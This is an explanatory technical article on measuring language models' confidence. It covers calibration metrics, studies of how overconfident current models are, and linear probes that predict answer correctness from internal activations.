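# Reading and steering a language model's confidence with linear probes and contrastive activation addition

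## What is a language model's confidence, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A model's confidence is an estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct. The simplest way to get this estimate is to ask the model for it. Researchers with access to the numbers a model computes internally can instead fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that estimates whether an answer is right. They can also use contrastive activation addition, which changes those numbers while the model runs so that it expresses more or less confidence.

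### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small open models that Miao and Ungar (2026) examined in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector it received. Each token's running total is called the residual stream, and the value of that total at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

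A property such as "this answer is correct" need not sit in any single entry of the vector, so researchers look for it along a direction. A direction is another vector, $w$, with as many entries as the activation $h$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gives the dot product:

$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

With three entries instead of 4,096, the dot product of an activation (2, −1, 3) and a direction (1, 0, 0.5) is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. A property lies along $w$ if the dot product is reliably high for examples that have the property and low for examples that lack it. Miao and Ungar cite earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness and for refusing requests. Adding a positive multiple of $w$ to the activation raises the dot product, so the same direction can be used to read a property and to try to change it, though only an experiment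 can show whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Three measures

Token-probability confidence comes straight from the arithmetic of generation. On a multiple-choice question it can be as simple as the probability the model gives to the letter C. For a longer answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) set out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the natural extension is to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens:

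$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigned to the $t$-th token given the question and the preceding tokens. The product shrinks with every extra token, so researchers often take its $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths.

Stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model reports when asked, either in words ("fairly sure") or as a number. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, and for many commercial models it is the only measure outsiders can get.

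Empirical accuracy is the standard that the other two should match. To measure it, the experimenter asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the share of correct answers. Miao and Ungar drew 50 samples per question, which is enough to tell an easy question from a hard one but leaves a standard error of about seven percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Many questions fall at the extremes, where this error is smaller. In the training data that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 61% of the sampled responses belonged to questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

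These numbers can differ. Token probability applies to a particular wording, so a model that splits its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" gives each a modest probability, even though all three are the same correct answer. Token probability can also be too high when the model has a misconception. If the model produces the same wrong date in all 50 samples, its token probability is close to 1 and its empirical accuracy is 0.

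Written-out reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret as confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare token probabilities with correctness, but found that reasoning compromised the comparison. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, however weak the argument before it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text. With reasoning switched on, confidence measured by token probability matched accuracy less well in most settings, while confidence measured by agreement among repeated samples matched it better in all sixteen model and dataset pairs that had a non-reasoning baseline.

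Stated confidence has a different weakness. Because it is generated text, the number depends on how the request is phrased and on what training taught the model about how people talk. Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five in 91% of their reports on one task, much as people do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a stated figure reflects both whether the model has any internal signal of its own uncertainty and whether it puts that signal into words accurately. Most of the research on probes and steering is an attempt to separate the two.

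### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways, and neither guarantees the other. It is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

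$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower Brier score is better, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

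Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 answers right and gives 60% confidence every time. All ten answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the model's confidence doesn't help identify the four mistakes.

Now suppose that the model gives 95% on the six right answers and 75% on the four wrong ones. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the confidences are poorly calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the right answers and 0.75 for the wrong ones, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. The Brier score is about 0.23, almost the same as the 0.24 for the constant 60%. ECE also has the weakness that it depends on the bins. If a single bin ran from 50% to 100%, average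 confidence would be 0.87 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE would be 0.27 for the same answers.

The second kind of failure is much easier to repair, because anyone who has checked some of the model's answers can learn that "75%" means "wrong" and relabel the scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw token scores by a single constant, chosen on held-out questions, before they are converted to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes extreme probabilities less extreme. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a non-decreasing step function from raw confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. Neither method helps a model that always reports 60%, because its scores don't rank its answers. Kumaran (2026) left stated confidence unscaled in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC.

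Good discrimination is rarer than good calibration, and stated confidence is poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and measured AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token-probability confidence and 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical stated confidence. In one case, more than 98% of the stated scores were 100. Training a model to be better calibrated does not necessarily improve discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized the squared gap between confidence and outcome. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted among a few commonly used values to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy.

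### How well calibrated are current models?

Early findings, from 2022 to 2024, were mixed. According to the history in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two groups showed in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence under suitable prompting. Later work found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models did better. One suspected cause was the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The technical report for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, documented that this training affected calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that it generally harms calibration, even when accuracy improves.

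Models are still overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, but most were underconfident on easy ones, such as school science questions. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years, then checked the stated chances against US life tables. When the margin widened from one year to twenty, stated confidence rose from 34% to 81%, which was less than the rise in the true chance, from 10% to 92%.

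ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 newer models, three times each. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, took the same test.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
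| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best models did reasonably well, but a good result on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a calibration error of 51 percentage points. Some of the difference comes from the metric, since the leaderboard squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. Most of it is probably due to the difficulty of the questions, made worse by selection, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had already got wrong,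 and this favors questions that produce confident mistakes. Errors on the test have still fallen, from above 80 points when it launched to 39 for the current top scorer and 20 for the runner-up.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seem to be better calibrated, though it is unclear how much of this is due to the reasoning. On the life-expectancy task, Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models. However, the chat group included some small and old models, and the better ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below 0.10. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.117 when they raised the effort from low to standard, but did not improve further at high effort, and ECE barely changed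 across the settings. Reasoning can also make calibration worse. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which compares confidence before and after solving a problem, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less calibrated on logic problems after working through them. Wang and colleagues sampled three small open reasoning models on mathematics and found that they gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, with confidence also concentrated at the high end for wrong answers.

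A test published in September 2026 still found that models differed widely in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models from leading developers answer financial questions from a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 also put most of its answers above 90%, and its average confidence on those, 94.5%, almost exactly matched its accuracy. It did worse on the 20 answers where its confidence was 80% to 89%, getting 65% right. The sample was small, with 41 questions asked three times each. The automatic grader also tended to mark correct answers wrong, so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably narrower than 15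 points.

Developers could provide better calibration figures, since they already run their models on dozens of benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

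## How does a linear probe estimate the chance that an answer is right?

A linear probe needs the model's activations, so outside researchers mostly fit probes to models whose weights are public. A researcher asks the model many questions, records an activation for each one and whether the model got it right, and then looks for the probe weights that best predict whether an answer is right. Fitting the probe does not change the model. For a new question, computing the weighted sum of the activation's values takes almost no time.

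### Collecting and labelling answers

The labels have to be based on the answers of the model under study, because different models fail on different questions. The experimenter grades each answer against a reference by matching text, comparing final numbers or asking another model to judge. Grading errors make some labels wrong, so a probe fitted to them partly predicts the grader's mistakes.

A probe's training label can record whether a single answer was right or how often the model was right over many sampled answers to the same question. Single answers take less compute to collect, but they make noisy labels, since a question the model gets right 60% of the time is labelled 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) by chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on mathematics and coding problems. It used 50 answers per question from the smaller models but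 only five from GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, because of the compute required.

The choice of questions also matters, because a probe has few wrong answers to learn from if the model is almost always right. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used datasets on which its models had moderate accuracy, and avoided multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses would have counted as correct.

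### Choosing a token and a layer

A text of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 6,400 activations, and a probe usually needs only one of them. To predict success in advance, researchers usually take the activation at the last token of the prompt, since it can draw on the whole question. In chat models, a few formatting tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each of these. To judge an answer the model has already written, researchers can use the token immediately after the answer (the post-answer position) or average the activations over all of the answer's tokens.

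No layer is best for every model, so researchers usually try many layers and compare them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted probes at every second or fourth layer of six open models and found that probes on the early layers did poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that performance tended to keep rising toward the last layers in two Qwen models specialized in mathematics.

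### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression is the standard method for right-or-wrong labels. It takes the dot product of the activation $h$ and a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the resulting score $s$ into a probability:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose an activation has only two entries, $h$ = (2, 1), and the probe has weights $w$ = (0.8, −0.4) and $b$ = −0.5. The score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability is about 0.67. A score of 0 would give a probability of 0.5.

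An optimizer searches for the weights and constant that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of training answers and $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first part is the cost of poor predictions. A prediction of 0.67 costs 0.40 if the answer was right and 1.10 if it was wrong, and the cost of a mistake grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty.

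The second part, regularization, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, so large weights raise the total unless they improve the predictions enough to make up for it. Probes need this because activations often have more entries than the dataset has questions. For coding, Lugoloobi and colleagues had 458 training problems, and activations in models of this size have thousands of entries. Some set of weights will then almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A very small $\lambda$ allows this memorizing, while a very large one shrinks the weights toward zero, so every question gets nearly the same prediction.

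When the label is empirical accuracy, $a_i$, researchers usually choose ridge regression, which minimizes squared error with the same penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(a_i - w \cdot h_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A ridge regression probe predicts accuracy directly. If ridge regression had produced the weights in the example above, the prediction would be 0.7. The output can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so the probe can predict an accuracy of 110%.

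The difference-of-means probe needs no optimizer. It averages the activations for right answers, averages those for wrong answers, and uses the line from one average to the other as its direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones, $w$ is (2, −1), the same direction as the weights in the logistic example. The midpoint is (2, 1.5), so the activation (2, 1) scores about 0.22, slightly on the "right" side.

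Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, variation in the unrelated feature adds noise to any reading along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this noise by tilting its weights away from the unrelated feature. This improves its predictions, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt in this way if the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false examples. For prediction on similar data, Marks and Tegmark recommend adding the tilt to the difference of means by multiplying $w$ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together.

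Ridge regression on right-or-wrong labels falls between these two versions. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, its direction approaches the plain difference of means. With no penalty and enough data, it has the same direction as the corrected version. The penalty therefore affects the probe's direction as well as how closely it fits the data. The effect on direction matters little for prediction, but it matters more if the researcher wants to add the direction back into the model.

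### Selecting and testing

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes at different layers and token positions, using eight penalties from 0.001 to 10,000. For a model with 32 layers and five candidate positions, this would make 1,280 probes. The best of them would score well partly by chance, so its score on the questions used to choose it would be too high. The researchers therefore fitted the probes on one set of questions, chose the layer, position and penalty on a second, and tested the chosen probe once on a third. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, these sets held 6,000, 1,500 and 5,000 questions.

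Training and test data have to be split by question. If a researcher samples 50 answers to each question and divides the answers at random, nearly every test question will also appear in the training data, and a probe can do well by recognizing the question. Activations from a single chain of reasoning are also strongly correlated, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe fitted on the other four.

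Probes can work with little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from a difference-of-means probe with 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 matched the result from all 48,540. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 for a direction computed from fifty question-answer triples. Most of the computation goes into running the model. Once Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had stored the activations, fitting a probe on 10,000 of them took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

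### Turning a score into a probability

A probe can rank answers well and still give the wrong probabilities. The difference-of-means score is a distance along a line, so a score of 0.22 doesn't mean a 22% chance that the answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not convert their scores to probabilities, and measured only how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC.

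Logistic regression outputs a probability, but that probability depends partly on the share of right answers in the training data. Researchers often balance this data to hold equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose the probe in the worked example was fitted to balanced data, and the model normally gets 80% of questions right. The probe's 0.67 means odds of about two to one. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones in ordinary use, so the odds should be four times as high, or about eight to one, which is a probability of 0.89. The same correction applies to every question, so it doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but without it the probe's probabilities are too low.

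Changing the dataset can cause larger errors. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues fitted one probe on logic puzzles and another on older problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested both on the 2025 AIME. The logic probe ranked the answers as well as the AIME probe, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its expected calibration error was 0.31 against 0.10.

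The remedy is to rescale the scores using held-out questions that resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Platt scaling replaces $s$ with $As + C$ in the logistic formula and fits the constants $A$ and $C$. Lugoloobi and colleagues used it for their right-or-wrong probes, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier that outputs only a score. Miao and Ungar used isotonic regression, which fits a step function, on their ridge probes. Platt scaling needs less data than isotonic regression because it fits only two constants, but it can correct only an overall shift or stretch in the scores.

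### Early probes, 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question. An extra output added to the model gave this prediction, called P(IK) for "probability that I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the prediction toward two thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated, but calibration was often poor on other tasks. Because the entire model was trained along with the extra output, the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the information was already present in its activations. A probe on an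 unchanged model is a better test of that.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, left the model unchanged and also did without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-no question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It then looks for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behave as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. It minimizes the average of

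$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes the uninformative solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. For $p^+$ = 0.9 and $p^-$ = 0.2, the total is 0.05, while for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Features other than truth can also satisfy the formula, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method may find one of those instead.

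Azaria and Mitchell (2023) went back to using labelled data in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It was right 71% of the time on average for one model and 83% for another. Prompting the first model with a few labelled examples gave about 54% accuracy. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so these results were not evidence of a linear direction. Later work cited by Marks and Tegmark reported that it also failed on sentences containing the word "not".

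Burns and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and Azaria and Mitchell mostly did the same. The statements often came from a person or a template, whereas confidence concerns the model's own answers. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) fitted a probe to the model's own answers. Its method, ActCab, averages the last-layer activations of an unchanged Llama 2 7B over the answer's tokens and applies a single linear layer to the result.

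ActCab also changes the labels. Right-or-wrong labels push a probe's estimates toward 0 and 1, so Liu and colleagues first fitted ordinary probes, sorted the held-out answers into ten bins by predicted confidence, and replaced each answer's label with the accuracy of its bin. The final probe's average ECE over five question sets was 0.054, compared with 0.080 without this step and 0.089 for the best earlier method. The Brier score, which also reflects how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.177 to 0.172, so the new labels seem mainly to have improved calibration.

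### Predicting success before the answer

Miao and Ungar fitted ridge probes to three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The prompt asked only for a solution and did not mention confidence. They trained each probe to use the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict the model's accuracy over 50 samples.

Their most detailed results are for layer 21 of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before any assistant training. Along the probe's direction, the averages for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. Position along the direction had a correlation of 0.80 with empirical accuracy grouped into bins. At the best layer, the probe's predictions explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on held-out questions (R² = 0.55).

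An R² of 0.55 from one weighted sum is strong, but it leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. The result also depends on the setup. In a separate analysis, Miao and Ungar compressed the activations to 200 numbers and extracted ten directions for accuracy. These explained only 17% to 28% of the variation, excluding a small part that stated confidence could also explain.

A probe at the last token of the prompt also can't tell which of the 50 sampled answers are wrong, because the model hasn't written anything yet and the activation is the same for all of them. It can only estimate how often the model will succeed. On a question the model gets right half the time, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for every answer.

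Simple features of a question can also predict success, so a probe's result needs a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe on programming tasks and 0.657 for prompt length alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a model that used only which words the question contained. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the word-based model had 0.64.

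Probes of this kind did worse when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each. The targets were majority votes over five answers, and the AUROCs are averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Reasoning effort | Model's accuracy | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
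| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

This average depends partly on very few failures, because one of the three sets has only 30 problems and the model missed two of them at high effort. But the same pattern appeared on a larger test of nearly 3,000 problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. On that test a small neural network did even worse, at 0.11, so its recovery to 0.76 in the table may not generalize. The decline probably occurs because long reasoning gives the outcome more chances to change after the probe has made its prediction.

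Even these imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to assign each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort, weighing predicted success against cost. On MATH, this method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less.

### Before and after solving

If a model's working affects whether its answer is right, a probe should predict correctness better after the model has finished. Kale (2026) tested this in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, using five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Kale prompted each model before it solved a problem to ask how likely it was to succeed, and again afterwards to ask how likely its answer was to be right. Kale then fitted logistic regression to the activation at the end of each prompt to predict whether the answer was correct. The calibration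 errors below come from a smaller run than the AUROCs.

| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.156 | 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.231 | 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.275 | 0.224 |

Kale generated the answers without randomness, so each question already determined its answer, and the improvement must come from what the model computed while solving. The best probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC before solving and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. Logistic regression had a lower calibration error than ridge regression in every domain, and small neural networks did worst, probably because 600 training examples were too few for them.

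Kale's mathematics scores are low compared with the 0.84 that Lugoloobi and colleagues measured before the model answered. Kale used different models, fitted each probe on about 1,000 examples, while Lugoloobi and colleagues had 6,000 for MATH alone, and first compressed the activations to 128 numbers. Kale's activations also came from prompts about confidence, when the model was about to state a percentage. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so comparing Kale's scores before and after the answer is more informative than looking at their absolute values.

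Waiting for the answer more than doubles the compute needed for the estimate. Kale therefore used ridge regression to predict the after-solving probe's output from the earlier activation, instead of training on the right-or-wrong labels. AUROC rose to 0.731 for factual recall, 0.696 for logic and 0.652 for mathematics, which closed more than half of the gap in each domain. Probabilities may be better training targets because a value such as 0.6 marks a case as borderline, which is information that a label of 1 or 0 lacks.

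Zhang and colleagues studied the stretch between these two points in models that write out long reasoning. Such models often reach an answer and then try again. They split the reasoning wherever words like "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the intermediate answer in each part. They then fitted a probe to the last-layer activation at the end of each part. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often did just as well. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles. ECE was 0.10 or lower on all three.

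To find out how early the signal appears, Zhang and colleagues fitted probes at the ends of earlier paragraphs, using the correctness of the next intermediate answer as the label. On MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% at the halfway point and 74% just before the end, with a peak of 79%. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the best probe. AUROC also increased as the answer approached, which is better evidence of a real signal because always predicting "right" would give an AUROC of only 0.5.

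It is also unclear how much of that signal is a forecast. The model produced six or seven intermediate answers per problem, and many attempts only checked an answer that was already written. In those cases a probe could do well by detecting whether the existing answer was right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) addresses this by testing a probe early in the reasoning, before the model has committed to any answer. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the activations added little to predictions across questions, though they still helped separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

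The probe at the end of each part can be used to stop generation early, whether or not it forecasts anything. Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85 of being right, and took that answer as final. On MATH, this cut the number of generated tokens by about 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% without changing accuracy.

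## When does a probe reveal the model's own assessment of its answer?

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting any judgement the model has made about its answer. Hard questions, obscure topics and long prompts can lead to more errors, and activations contain information about all of them. A probe trained on right-or-wrong labels will use any of this information that helps it predict errors. The probe may still be useful for flagging likely errors, but an outsider could get the same information by reading the question. To show that a probe detects something specific to the model, researchers have to rule out these simpler explanations.

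### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn the labels by itself, using the activations only to tell the examples apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

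Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

In correctness experiments, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should perform at chance, because the test questions are new and memorized labels should not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports an exception in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. One probe picked the best answer from a group of candidates, where chance was 28%. With shuffled labels, it still picked a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, for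 unknown reasons. The real probe's 40% at an early layer on the first pass is therefore weaker evidence than its lead over chance suggests, since it beat the shuffled control by only six points. By the fourth pass, the lead over the control was 19 points.

A probe that reads only difficulty would still pass a shuffled-label test, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and difficulty along with every other link.

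### Length, wording, topic and ambiguity

Prompt length is the easiest of these features to remove. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* fitted a regression that predicts each of the activation's 2,560 entries from the number of tokens in the prompt, subtracted the predictions, and refitted the probe to what was left. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, while length alone gave 0.657. Three nonlinear models did no better with length than a linear one, so length explains little of the result.

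Researchers can test for information in the wording by checking whether a separate classifier, given only the text, does as well as the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues converted each question into 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI text-embedding model, which has no access to the model under study, and fitted a classifier to the same right-or-wrong labels. On trivia questions like those used for fitting, this classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.85 and the probe's was 0.80.

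The text of the model's reasoning is also informative. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and the text classifier 0.77. This lead was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum evidence that the probe used information in the activations. Their probe was a small transformer network, so a linear probe would probably not have done better.

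A question's topic also contributes to a probe's predictions, at least for factual questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns, and found that these alone accounted for a substantial part of the predictive power on factual questions and on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, predictions depended on the structure of the problem, which this reduction destroys. The signal on factual questions could still reflect what the model knows. If a model has learned little about a person, the person's name may produce a weak response inside the model, which would be a reasonable basis for low confidence.

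Ambiguous questions also cause errors, since the model may answer one reading while the grader expects another. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for directions that represent ambiguity. They averaged the differences in activations between paired sentences, one ambiguous and the other rewritten to have a single meaning. Pairing keeps the topic and most of the wording constant. Adding the resulting vectors changed the models' judgements of whether a sentence was ambiguous. The effect was weak, but it was larger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

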